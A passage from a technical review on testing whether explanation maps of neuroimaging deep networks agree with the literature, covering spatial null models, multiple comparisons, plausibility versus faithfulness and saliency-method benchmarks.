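A fairer test compares the real correlation with correlations from surrogate maps, which are as smooth as the real map but have their peaks and troughs in random places. The researcher leaves one map alone, generates N surrogates of the other, and computes

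p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

where k is the number of surrogates whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. With 10,000 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. The same procedure works for Dice overlap or any other measure of similarity. Three methods of making the surrogates are common or promising.

**The spin test.** Alexander-Bloch and colleagues introduced this method in 2018, and it is probably the most widely used:

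1. Project the surface of each hemisphere onto a sphere.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle, carrying the map's values with it.
3. Give each point of the cortex the value that has landed nearest to it.
4. Correlate the result with the other map, which has not moved.
5. Repeat 1,000 to 10,000 times.

For a map of parcels, software usually rotates the centre of each parcel instead. If it then gives each parcel the nearest value, some values appear twice and others disappear, according to *Choosing and Using Null Models* (2026). *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* (2024) describes a version that avoids this by finding the best one-to-one match between old and new positions.

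**Matched variograms.** Burt and colleagues start from the variogram, which describes how much values differ at each distance:

γ(h) = half the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over pairs of locations a distance h apart

In a smooth map, γ is small at short distances and rises. In a map of pure noise it is flat. Their software, BrainSMASH, makes a surrogate as follows:

1. Shuffle the map's values among all locations, which destroys the autocorrelation.
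2. Replace each value with a weighted average of its k nearest neighbours.
3. Fit a line, βγ′ + α, that brings the smoothed map's variogram γ′ as close as possible to the original's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several values of k and keep the best fit.
5. Compute the surrogate as √|β| x′ + √|α| z, where x′ is the smoothed map and z is random noise.

Step 5 works because multiplying a map by √β multiplies its variogram by β, and independent noise raises the variogram by the same amount at every distance.

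**Rotated eigenmodes.** Koussis and colleagues build surrogate maps from geometric eigenmodes, the wave patterns that fit the shape of the cortex. These range from a single broad swing across the whole surface to fine ripples, and any map on the surface is a weighted sum of them. The researchers group eigenmodes of similar wavelength, with three in the first group, five in the second and seven in the third. They mix the patterns within each group by a random rotation, then add them up with the original weights. The surrogate has the same amount of broad and fine variation as the real map, but in different places.

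### False positives

To test these methods, researchers simulate pairs of smooth maps with no true relationship and count how often the p-value falls below 0.05. A sound method does this 5% of the time. Koussis and colleagues used 1,000 pairs at each of seven levels of smoothness, and found these rates at two of the higher levels:

| Method | Smoothness α = 2 | Smoothness α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated eigenmodes | 5.0% | 5.2% |
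| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Matched variograms (BrainSMASH) | 29.2% | 36.3% |

For comparison, NiSpace gives 60 to 70% for shuffling the parcels. Its benchmark also measured the smoothness of 1,334 Neurosynth maps, which on average fell between simulated maps with α = 1 and α = 2. The last column therefore exaggerates the problem for a typical term, though the smoothest terms reach that level.

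The eigenmode method looks best here, but its developers ran the comparison and adjusted the number of eigenmodes to the smoothness of the simulated maps, using as few as three to eight for the smoothest. An independent test would be more convincing.

Markello and Misic (2021) tested ten published procedures in *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps*. Procedures that ignored spatial autocorrelation produced far more false positives than those that accounted for it, but even the latter produced too many. The choice of atlas made little difference.

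Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) traced the spin test's excess false positives to the projection of the folded cortex onto a sphere (*The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*). The projection stretches some distances and shrinks others, so a rotated map no longer has quite the right smoothness once it is back on the brain. The false positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness for maps simulated directly on a sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps simulated on the cortex. Discarding the worst 77.5% of rotations brought the rate back to 5%, but the remaining rotated maps resembled the original more closely, which makes real relationships harder to detect.

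The choice of null model can determine whether a correlation is significant. Koussis and colleagues correlated the main pattern in Neurosynth's term maps with the main pattern of gene expression. The p-value was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with rotated eigenmodes. Someone who tried all three and reported only the lowest p-value could claim a significant correlation. Researchers should therefore choose the null model in advance, as they should the reference term.

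Tests against null models can also miss real agreement. In further simulations by Koussis and colleagues, these tests often failed to detect true correlations between very smooth maps, because random smooth maps also correlate strongly. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that an explanation map disagrees with the literature.

### The medial wall and the subcortex

The medial wall is the part of each hemisphere's inner surface that has no cortex, and so no cortical data. Rotating the map moves this hole elsewhere on the map. The neuromaps implementation that Koussis and colleagues used leaves the missing values out, so each surrogate covers less of the cortex than the real map. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) fills in each missing value with that of the next closest parcel. Variogram matching and eigenmodes avoid the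 problem because they never rotate the cortex as a whole.

The spin test rotates the cortical surface, which doesn't include subcortical regions such as the amygdala, so some researchers test those regions differently. *The role of network connectivity and transcriptomic vulnerability* (2026), a study of multiple sclerosis, uses the spin test for the cortex but shuffles the subcortical labels at random. That shuffling ignores autocorrelation, so the subcortical p-values could be too small, just as ordinary p-values can be.

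One better option is to adapt the spin test, as *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) does by giving the striatum, thalamus and globus pallidus a sphere each. Another is Moran spectral randomization, which *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* (2026) uses. It breaks a map into spatial patterns based on the distances between locations, then randomises how they combine to make surrogate maps. NiSpace also uses this method, but runs it separately for the cortex and the subcortex. This keeps any general difference between the two, such as a model giving all subcortical parcels low attention, in the surrogates, so it isn't mistaken for specific agreement. For very smooth maps, however, NiSpace found that this approach produces only about eight distinct surrogates.

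A spin test of Neurosynth's "emotion" map, for example, would leave out the amygdala and hippocampus, the regions a reader would most want to check.

### Broad gradients that many maps share

Even a perfect null model tests only whether the explanation map agrees with the reference better than a random map of the same smoothness would. Unlike random maps, many real brain maps follow the same gradient, from regions that handle sensation and movement to association regions, which combine many kinds of information. Researchers call this gradient the sensorimotor-association axis.

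*Myelination across cortical hierarchies and depths in humans and macaques* (2025) lists functional connectivity, expansion of the cortex during evolution, metabolism, blood flow, gene expression and cortical thickness among the inputs to a widely used map of the axis. Maps of such different things can therefore agree well beyond chance. Koussis and colleagues found that the main pattern of gene expression correlated significantly with cortical thickness, a structural measure related to myelin, and the main gradient of functional connectivity under all three null models they used.

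If an explanation map and the "face" map each correlate 0.5 with the axis and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. Surrogate maps follow the axis only by accident, so with enough independent data the test will correctly reject chance. The test would also reject chance if the network gave more weight to sensory regions in every task, perhaps because their signal was cleaner.

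A partial correlation removes the shared part:

r_em·g = (r_em − r_eg r_mg) / √[(1 − r_eg²)(1 − r_mg²)]

Here e is the explanation map, m is the reference map and g is the gradient. In the example, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.25, so the partial correlation is zero. This adjustment can also remove real agreement, because a network that recognises faces should rely on visual regions, which lie towards the sensory end of the gradient, so it makes sense to report the correlation with and without it.

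Shared patterns have caused similar problems in studies that match brain maps with gene sets. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* (2024) describes simulations in which, with some test statistics, several random brain maps correlated significantly with every simulated gene set, even under a spatial null model. Such a result isn't evidence of a specific link to any one gene set, and an explanation map that matches every Neurosynth term likewise isn't evidence of a specific link to any one term.

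### Stricter baselines

The simplest baseline is the map's correlation with a term that should be unrelated to the network. If a face network's map correlates 0.25 with "face" and 0.22 with "music", most of the agreement is not specific to faces. The two terms' maps should be similarly smooth and based on similar numbers of studies. Comparing with a related term, such as "visual", is a harder test.

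The average of the maps for all terms shows where studies report activity, whatever their subject. Suppose the explanation map correlates 0.40 with the "face" map and 0.35 with the average map, and the "face" map correlates 0.60 with the average map. The partial correlation between the explanation map and the "face" map, controlling for the average map, is then 0.25. Controlling for the average map matters most with uniformity maps and ordinary ALE maps, because the association test already removes some of the activity that all topics share.

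A researcher can also make an explanation map from the network before training, using the same scans, atlas and mask. The untrained weights contain nothing about the task, but the map can still have structure. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the scan and the reference input, so parcels with a strong signal can stand out whatever the weights are. If the map correlates 0.30 with the literature before training and 0.40 after, training raised the agreement by only 0.10.

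A stricter test is to train the network on the real scans with the labels in random order. *Regional sex differences in human cortical anatomy vary in their morphometric bases* (2026) does something similar without a network. Alongside the spin test, it reassigns people to groups at random 10,000 times and rebuilds the map of group differences each time. These maps come from real brains, so they preserve anatomy, uneven smoothness and the medial wall without having to model them. Training a network 10,000 times is rarely practical, but 19 times may be. If the real map agrees with the reference better than all 19 shuffled-label maps do, p is 1/20, or 0.05.

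When the reference is each person's own GLM map instead of a meta-analytic map, a researcher can compare people with the SPICE test. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* that SPICE compares the average correlation between two maps from the same person with the average when the maps come from different people. They stress that SPICE tests a different hypothesis from the spin test, which concerns group averages, so the two tests can disagree without either being wrong. SPICE can't be used with a Neurosynth map, which has no individual versions.

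### Every class against every term

When a network has several classes, the researcher can compare every class's explanation map with every term's map. The table below shows invented correlations for a network that, like DeepLight, distinguishes faces, bodies, places and tools.

| Network's map for | "face" | "body" | "place" | "tools" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
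| Bodies | 0.38 | **0.36** | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Places | 0.22 | 0.12 | **0.45** | 0.18 |
| Tools | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | **0.21** |

The matching pairs, in bold, average 0.36 and the other twelve pairs average 0.21, so more than half of the agreement in the matching pairs is not specific to the category. The maps for faces and places match their own terms best. The map for bodies matches "face" slightly better than "body", and the map for tools matches "body" better than "tools".

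There are 24 ways to pair four maps with four terms. The correct pairing has the highest total, 1.42, so p is 1/24, or about 0.04. The runner-up, which swaps faces and bodies, totals 1.39. Every pairing uses each row and each column once, so a term that resembles all four maps raises all 24 totals equally. The test therefore allows for smoothness and shared gradients without simulating either. The low p-value supports the set as a whole, but the rows for bodies and tools don't support claims about those two categories.

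This approach needs several classes with clearly different terms. With three classes, there are only six ways to pair classes with terms, so p can't go below 0.17. Terms that Neurosynth can barely separate, such as "executive" and "working memory", will make even a good network score poorly. A network that only distinguishes patients from controls has too few classes, but a researcher could build the table from several networks, each trained on a different condition.

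### When many terms, layers or heads are tried

The more terms a map is compared with, the more likely it is to match one well by chance. If a map is unrelated to all of 50 independent terms, the probability that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With an effective sample of 30, the highest of the 50 correlations would typically be about 0.4. Even if the attention heads in *SIM* were unrelated to every Neurosynth topic, about 15 of its 300 correlations would probably pass an uncorrected 5% threshold.

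The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 300 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. A spin test with 1,000 rotations can't produce a p-value below about 0.001, so no result could pass without more rotations, at least 5,999 in this case.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when terms overlap, as "face" and "faces" do. A better method for term ranking uses the highest correlation as the test statistic:

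1. Find the best match among all terms and all heads.
2. Generate a surrogate for each head's map, using the same rotation for every head.
3. Correlate the surrogates with all the terms and record only the highest value.
4. Repeat, and count how often a surrogate's best match is at least as good as the real one.

Similar terms rise and fall together in step 3, so they count as little more than one test. Using the same rotation for every head also preserves the similarities between heads.

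Researchers who can accept a few errors in their list of matching terms can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* (2023) combines spatial null models with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence between the tests.

The number of comparisons should include all those the researcher tried, not just those in the final figure. Four layers, six heads and 50 terms make 1,200 correlations, and using two saliency methods or two masks would double that. Choosing the best head and term in half the participants and confirming the match in the other half doesn't rule out a chance match, because the same network will probably produce nearly the same group map in both halves. An accidental resemblance to a Neurosynth map would then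 appear in both.

In the conference abstract *Decontextualizing neuroscience*, Royer (2025) criticises long series of pairwise correlations between brain maps chosen with little justification. She recommends deciding beforehand whether a comparison is confirmatory or exploratory, and reporting the choice. A confirmatory test of an attention map would fix the term, layer, head, mask and null model before anyone looks at the map. An exploratory search can still suggest which term to test next, ideally with a network trained on different data.

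## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

A correlation that passes a strict null model shows that an explanation map resembles the literature, but not that the map describes how the network reached its answers. Researchers call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness. In a benchmark on fMRI data, the saliency methods that did well on one did badly on the other.

### What the two words mean

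Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They were writing about language models, and found that many authors confused the two or didn't say which they meant.

Comparing an explanation map with Neurosynth measures plausibility. The reference map represents what an informed person would expect to see, and it does not depend on the network being explained.

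A map can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a program displays Neurosynth's "face" map whenever the network answers "face", regardless of how the network reached that answer. The map would match the literature perfectly but contain no information about which voxels the network used.

A map can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose people tend to move their heads during face blocks, and the network has learned to detect the movement from signal changes at the edge of the brain. An accurate map then shows a bright rim and almost nothing in the fusiform gyrus. It would score badly against Neurosynth, even though the researcher needs to see it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that plausibility scores are unfairly low for accurate explanations of flawed models, because the scores rest on prior knowledge that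 is independent of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Someone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation, so people who do need it can only judge whether it seems right. They also reject tests that rely on correct labels, because an explanation should be just as faithful when the model is wrong.

Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

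Tests of faithfulness therefore have to use the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that change sharply between nearly identical inputs are then unfaithful.
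- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts with the highest scores should then change the prediction, and deleting those with the lowest should not.

Most tests on brain scans use deletion, but brain scans violate the assumption of independence, because neighbouring voxels carry much the same information.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies the model. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests that rely on different assumptions can give different results.

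### Whether plausibility is worth measuring

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, advise against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explainable AI (XAI) methods. They cite a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

They argue that once a researcher has a map, learning that it looks plausible adds no evidence that it is faithful. Its plausibility depends on what people expect, and those expectations have no influence on the model, which its faithfulness depends on.

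They worry most about plausible explanations of wrong answers, which they call misleading explanations. In an earlier experiment, they asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade the brain tumours in 25 scans each, using an AI model's suggestion and a heatmap. The surgeons also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement. A new analysis supported the idea that doctors are more likely to go along with the AI when its explanation looks plausible. That tendency helps only if plausible heatmaps mostly accompany right answers. In the group's previous work on two medical imaging tasks, the heatmaps for wrong predictions were about as plausible as those for right ones.

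Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%. If the doctor accepts half of the AI's suggestions, regardless of whether they are right, the two together are right 75% of the time. Accepting more suggestions brings the figure closer to 80% but never above it, so the AI alone would do at least as well. Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove a general version of this result.

Now suppose the maps look better when the AI is right, so the doctor accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted right suggestions make up 72% of all cases and the accepted wrong ones 6%. The doctor decides the other 22% alone with the usual 70% accuracy, and so gets another 15.4% of all cases right. Together they get 87.4% of cases right, more than either could alone.

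Jin, Li and Hamarneh keep plausibility as an intermediate measure. They want developers to make plausibility correlate with whether the model's answer is right, rather than make explanations as plausible as possible. In one of their studies of tumour grading, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4 across 16 explanation methods.

Other papers give plausibility a larger role. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can make sense of an explanation only if it fits their intuitions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility among its criteria because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says explanations should be both plausible and faithful, and warns that an explanation that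 is only plausible can deceive its users.

Easy acceptance can also be a drawback, because people who have a plausible explanation tend not to look for a more accurate one (*Sensible AI*, 2022). For example, a radiologist who sees a reasonable saliency map might not examine it closely enough to notice that the model relies on a spurious correlation. Jacovi and Goldberg go further in their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

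The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a map's plausibility depends on both the network and the explanation method. If a researcher chooses the method in advance and the map looks strange, the network may have a fault worth investigating. Comparing the map with Neurosynth is useful for this check, but harmful as a way to choose between methods, because the researcher is then selecting for maps that match Neurosynth.

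### The 2023 benchmark

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack measured both properties for nine saliency methods applied to the same fMRI networks. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | States to tell apart | Chance | Average accuracy (range over ten training runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-rejection | 58 | Heat on the forearm, social rejection | 50% | 89.3% (86.9–91.5%) |
| Motor | 44 | Moving the left hand, right hand, left foot, right foot or tongue | 20% | 96.2% (94.4–98.8%) |
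| Working memory | 44 | Seeing bodies, faces, places or tools | 25% | 77.8% (71.9–82.0%) |

In the rejection task, people looked at a photo of an ex-partner and thought about the break-up. The other two datasets came from the Human Connectome Project. In the working-memory data, the networks mostly confused bodies with tools.

A GLM first condensed each trial into a single brain map, and the networks classified these maps rather than raw scans. This probably makes every saliency map somewhat more like a GLM map, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour one saliency method over another.

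Each model was a 3D convolutional network, which slides small cubic filters over the brain map to detect local patterns. It had three or four layers of filters, then a layer that gave a probability for each state. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack compared 192 configurations for each dataset, trained the best one ten times, and tested it on the 20% of people they had set aside.

Five of the nine saliency methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other four are variations:

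- InputXGradient multiplies each voxel's gradient by its reading.
- DeepLift SHAP averages DeepLift's scores over many reference inputs, in this case 50 brain maps drawn at random from the data.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but passes only positive values back through the network.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the result of Guided Backpropagation by a coarse map of the areas that mattered in the last layer of filters.

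Thomas, Ré and Poldrack always mapped the evidence for the true state, even when the network had predicted a different one, as it did in about 22% of the working-memory test trials. Their benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well the methods explain the network's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against relying on correct labels in this way.

#### Agreement with other evidence

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack compared the network's maps with those from a GLM analysis of the same data and with maps that NeuroQuery predicted from short phrases such as "face perception" and "pain perception". NeuroQuery didn't distinguish left from right for hand and foot movements, so they compared the network's maps for each hand with a single "hand" map, and did the same for the feet.

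They measured similarity with mutual information. A network can recognise a state partly from voxels that become less active, so a useful voxel may have a high score in the saliency map and a negative value in the GLM map. A correlation would count that as disagreement. They found the same pattern when they repeated the GLM comparison with Pearson correlation.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM agreed best with both kinds of reference map, followed by plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The other five methods agreed less well. The ranking was broadly the same for individual people's maps and group maps.

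For faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, but DeepLift SHAP marked only a small part of it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation also highlighted the temporal and parietal areas in the GLM map. The methods that agreed less well mostly missed these areas.

#### Occlusion

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack measured faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero and testing the network again. They increased the share of voxels set to zero from 0 to 50% and recorded when accuracy first fell to chance. If a method has correctly identified the voxels the network depends on, accuracy should fall to chance after only a few are removed.

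Decoding accuracy collapsed with the least occlusion for DeepLift, DeepLift SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and InputXGradient. The four methods that had agreed best with the GLM and NeuroQuery required more occlusion to produce the same drop.

The test is biased toward the methods that won. In the earlier example of a model with output 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 4, setting region 1 to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting region 2 to zero lowers it by 4. Those are the scores from InputXGradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a zero reference. A plain gradient scores the regions 2 and 1, so a researcher using it would remove region 1 first, even though that lowers the output less. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad also ignore the sign, so a researcher using them will sometimes remove a voxel that counts against the right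 answer, which makes the network more confident in that answer. A gradient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes, but occlusion is a large change.

Occlusion also produces brain maps unlike any the network has seen. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack note that the network may consistently assign an occluded map to the wrong state, which would explain why accuracy sometimes fell below chance. For the same reason, accuracy can fall through the chance level while useful information remains, so their interpretation of that level as the point where all such information is gone is too strong.

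#### Randomisation checks

The benchmark also included two checks from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). These checks use the same controls as the stricter baselines described earlier, random weights and shuffled training labels, but compare each resulting map with the network's original map instead of with the literature. If the two maps are nearly the same, the original map can't reflect what the network learned.

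Adebayo and colleagues tried these checks on image classifiers. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A map can therefore look sensible for reasons unrelated to the network.

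The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to about zero when they included the signs.

In the fMRI benchmark, the networks memorised 76% to 95% of the shuffled training labels, depending on the dataset, and performed close to chance on other data. In both checks, the maps from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and DeepLift SHAP changed more than those from the other methods. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM therefore passed the checks on brain data, although they had failed on photographs.

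*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a possible reason. It shows that the result of the weight check depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes the check when each image contains two objects and only one of them determines the label. If a photograph contains a single object, a method that outlines it will give similar maps for trained and untrained networks, even if the method works.

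The benchmark's measure of change, mutual information, may also have affected the results. It can stay high when the scores change sign but not size, as happened with integrated gradients on photographs. This may partly explain the poor results for integrated gradients and similar methods on brain data. A signed correlation would show whether their maps really stayed the same.

#### The results together

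The table gives the verdicts of Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, which are relative because the statistical tests compared the other methods with DeepLift rather than with a fixed threshold.

| Method | Agrees with GLM and NeuroQuery | Faithful under occlusion | Changes with shuffled labels | Changes with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
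| Integrated gradients | No | Yes | No | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No | Yes | No | No |
| InputXGradient | No | Yes | No | No |
| Plain gradients | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided GradCAM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Every method has a "yes" in exactly one of the first two columns. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than nine independent methods would give, because the methods fall into two families. The five faithful ones all take the size of the voxel's reading into account, and the other four are all variants of the gradient. The benchmark therefore compares two families of methods on three datasets.

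The trade-off also applies to methods, not individual maps. If one network's integrated gradients map matches Neurosynth better than another's, the benchmark gives no reason to think that the better-matching map is less faithful.

### Redundancy

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack attribute the trade-off to redundancy. A mental state usually changes the activity of large clusters of voxels, and a network can identify the state from only some of them. A perfectly faithful map highlights only the voxels that the network used, while a GLM or a meta-analysis highlights every voxel associated with the state. In their view, gradients agree better with the literature because they highlight the wider set of voxels to which the output is sensitive.

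Suppose ten parcels respond to faces and all carry nearly the same signal. The literature reports all ten, but the network relies on only three. A faithful map highlights those three, so its Dice overlap with the reference map is 2 × 3 / (3 + 10), or 0.46, even though every parcel the network uses is a known face region.

This explanation fits the face maps, in which the more faithful methods mostly left out regions that the GLM identified. It is probably incomplete, because the occlusion test favours the same methods for a separate reason. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack report that the maps varied little between the ten training runs. If the voxels were fully interchangeable, we would expect networks from different runs to use different ones, so the networks may rely mainly on the voxels with the clearest signal. A direct test would be to delete the voxels a network used and train a new one on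 the rest. If the new network is just as accurate, the deleted voxels were redundant.

A poor match with Neurosynth is therefore not enough reason to reject a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates six models of EEG data (electrical activity recorded from the scalp), calls relevance in task-appropriate regions a necessary but not sufficient condition for trustworthy decoding. This condition is reasonable if it means that a model should use at least some of the expected regions, but requiring the map to cover all of them would be too strict.

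Redundancy can explain why a known face region is missing from the map, but not why the map highlights a region with no known link to faces. An extra region is more suspicious, though it could be a suppressor that the network uses to cancel noise. A single overlap score mixes these two kinds of mismatch, so reporting both the share of highlighted voxels inside the reference map and the share of the reference map they cover is more informative. In the example with ten parcels, those figures are 100% and 30%.

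### Choosing a method for each research aim

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack give different advice for the two aims of explaining a model. To find out how a network makes its decisions, they recommend reference-based methods. They prefer DeepLift SHAP because it was faithful and did well in both randomisation checks. It takes more computing time because it compares each scan with many others, so they suggest ordinary DeepLift when time is short. They suggest integrated gradients when the network contains functions that DeepLift's software doesn't support. They write that all three methods did well in the randomisation checks, but according to their table only DeepLift SHAP did.

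They recommend gradient-based methods for studies that use the network only as a tool to learn how mental states relate to brain activity. They prefer Guided Backpropagation for convolutional networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and plain gradients for other networks.

The 2022 preprint *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* also recommended layer-wise relevance propagation for the first aim and SmoothGrad for the second. Neither method did well in the randomisation checks of the published version, which no longer recommends them.

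The advice for studying a network's decisions is sound, but the occlusion test tends to favour the recommended methods. The advice for studying the brain is harder to accept because it favours the methods that best reproduce the GLM and NeuroQuery maps, so a researcher who follows it will tend to find what those maps already show. A method that revealed a real effect missing from those maps would score worse in this comparison. Jin, Li and Hamarneh would also object to choosing a method for its plausibility, although they are mainly concerned with systems that people use to make decisions.

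Thomas, Ré and Poldrack suggest that many studies don't need deep networks. They think a simpler model that is easier to explain will often be enough for a study that covers only a few mental states in tens of people, up to about a hundred.

### Transformers and other recent models

The benchmark tested convolutional networks and did not include attention maps, so its results may not apply to transformers. No direct replication on fMRI transformers seems to have appeared by late 2026. The review *Transformers for fMRI analysis* warns against reading attention maps as mechanisms of disease.

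The closest recent work, *EEG-Xplain* (2026), tests EEG foundation models, which learn from large general datasets before developers adapt them to specific tasks. For one type of abnormal brain activity, it compares the importance that each saliency method gave to segments of the recording with the resulting drop in the model's confidence. For BIOT, one of the models, the rank correlation was positive with all six saliency methods, and significant for integrated gradients and a related method. For another, LaBraM, the correlations were low and not significant. *EEG-Xplain* mentions redundancy between segments as a common cause of such results. But the sample sizes were 9 for BIOT and 5 for LaBraM. With five data points, a rank correlation has to be perfect to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the LaBraM result is nearly uninformative.

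*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) is an example of how researchers now tend to report a plausible map. It applies integrated gradients to three models that decode speech from fMRI. All three relied more on the side of the temporal lobe and on smaller patches of the frontal lobe, which fits the known language network. The paper calls this encouraging, because the models were given no information about where language is processed, but says that it doesn't establish a causal role for those regions. The maps also lacked the expected difference between the left and right hemispheres.

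#### BrainCoDec

A transformer called BrainCoDec is a clearer example of attention and occlusion supporting different conclusions. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) introduces it to identify what someone is looking at without training on that person's scans. BrainCoDec first uses example images and the person's brain responses to them to estimate what each voxel responds to. It then combines these estimates with the voxels' readings for a new image to predict a list of numbers that describes the image. With 200 example images from a new person, it ranked the right image first 22.7% of the time and in the top five 54.0%.

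Attention in the last layer was high in areas that respond to faces and bodies when people looked at faces, and in three areas that respond to scenes when they looked at places. These maps closely matched the results of a functional localizer, a separate scan that identifies such areas in the same person. The localizer is a better reference than Neurosynth because it reflects the individual's own brain.

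The developers then removed the areas specialised for a category and tested BrainCoDec on images that strongly activated those areas. The predictions barely got worse for faces, food and words, but got somewhat worse for places. The developers conclude that BrainCoDec doesn't depend on any single functional region.

The experiment doesn't show that the attention map was unfaithful, because occlusion measures whether the model needs a region, not whether it normally uses it. BrainCoDec may use the face areas when they are available and switch to other voxels when they aren't. Its training encourages this, because each step used a random selection of 200 to 4,000 voxels.

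To test more directly whether BrainCoDec uses the face areas, a researcher could keep them but replace their readings with those from a different image. If the prediction moved towards that other image, BrainCoDec would be using the face areas.

Attention may also have matched the localizer closely for the simpler reason that it followed strong signals in general. The developers selected the face images because they produced the strongest activity in the face areas, and the attention layers receive each voxel's reading as part of their input. Face images that produced only average activity in those areas would be a better test.

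#### A benchmark of 13 models

Accurate models can also produce maps that match the literature poorly. *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (Ding, Dan and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 deep learning models on 34,887 fMRI samples from six public databases. Seven models use the connections between brain regions, and six use the time series. In one test, the models used 360 cortical regions to recognise which of seven tasks a person was doing. After training on each person's first scan, they correctly classified between 73.0% and 98.0% of the second scans.

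Ding and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the features each model had learned, and mapped the 40 regions with the largest weights. They call these attention maps, although the weights come from the regression, not an attention layer. They showed maps for ten models. The map for a graph network with 84.7% accuracy included most of the regions involved in movement, but often didn't give them the highest weights. The map for a convolutional network with 98.0% accuracy included more of the language regions. Overall, the highlighted regions were scattered and only partly matched the known patterns for each task.

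Ding and colleagues suspect that the models' layers mix information from different regions, so a feature labeled as one region's may no longer describe that region. If they are right, the maps are unfaithful, and the mismatch reveals little about what the models relied on. Redundancy could also produce gaps in the maps, but it wouldn't explain why the maps highlight unrelated regions.

The time-series models may also have had a shortcut. Scans for the seven tasks ranged from 176 to 405 time points, and Ding and colleagues padded the shorter ones with zeros to equalise their length. A model could therefore recognise some tasks just by where the zeros begin. If it did, we would not expect even a faithful map to resemble the literature. Cutting every scan to 176 time points would remove this clue, and blanking out the 40 highlighted regions would show whether a model needs them.

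## How agreement can come from prior knowledge instead of the model's reasoning

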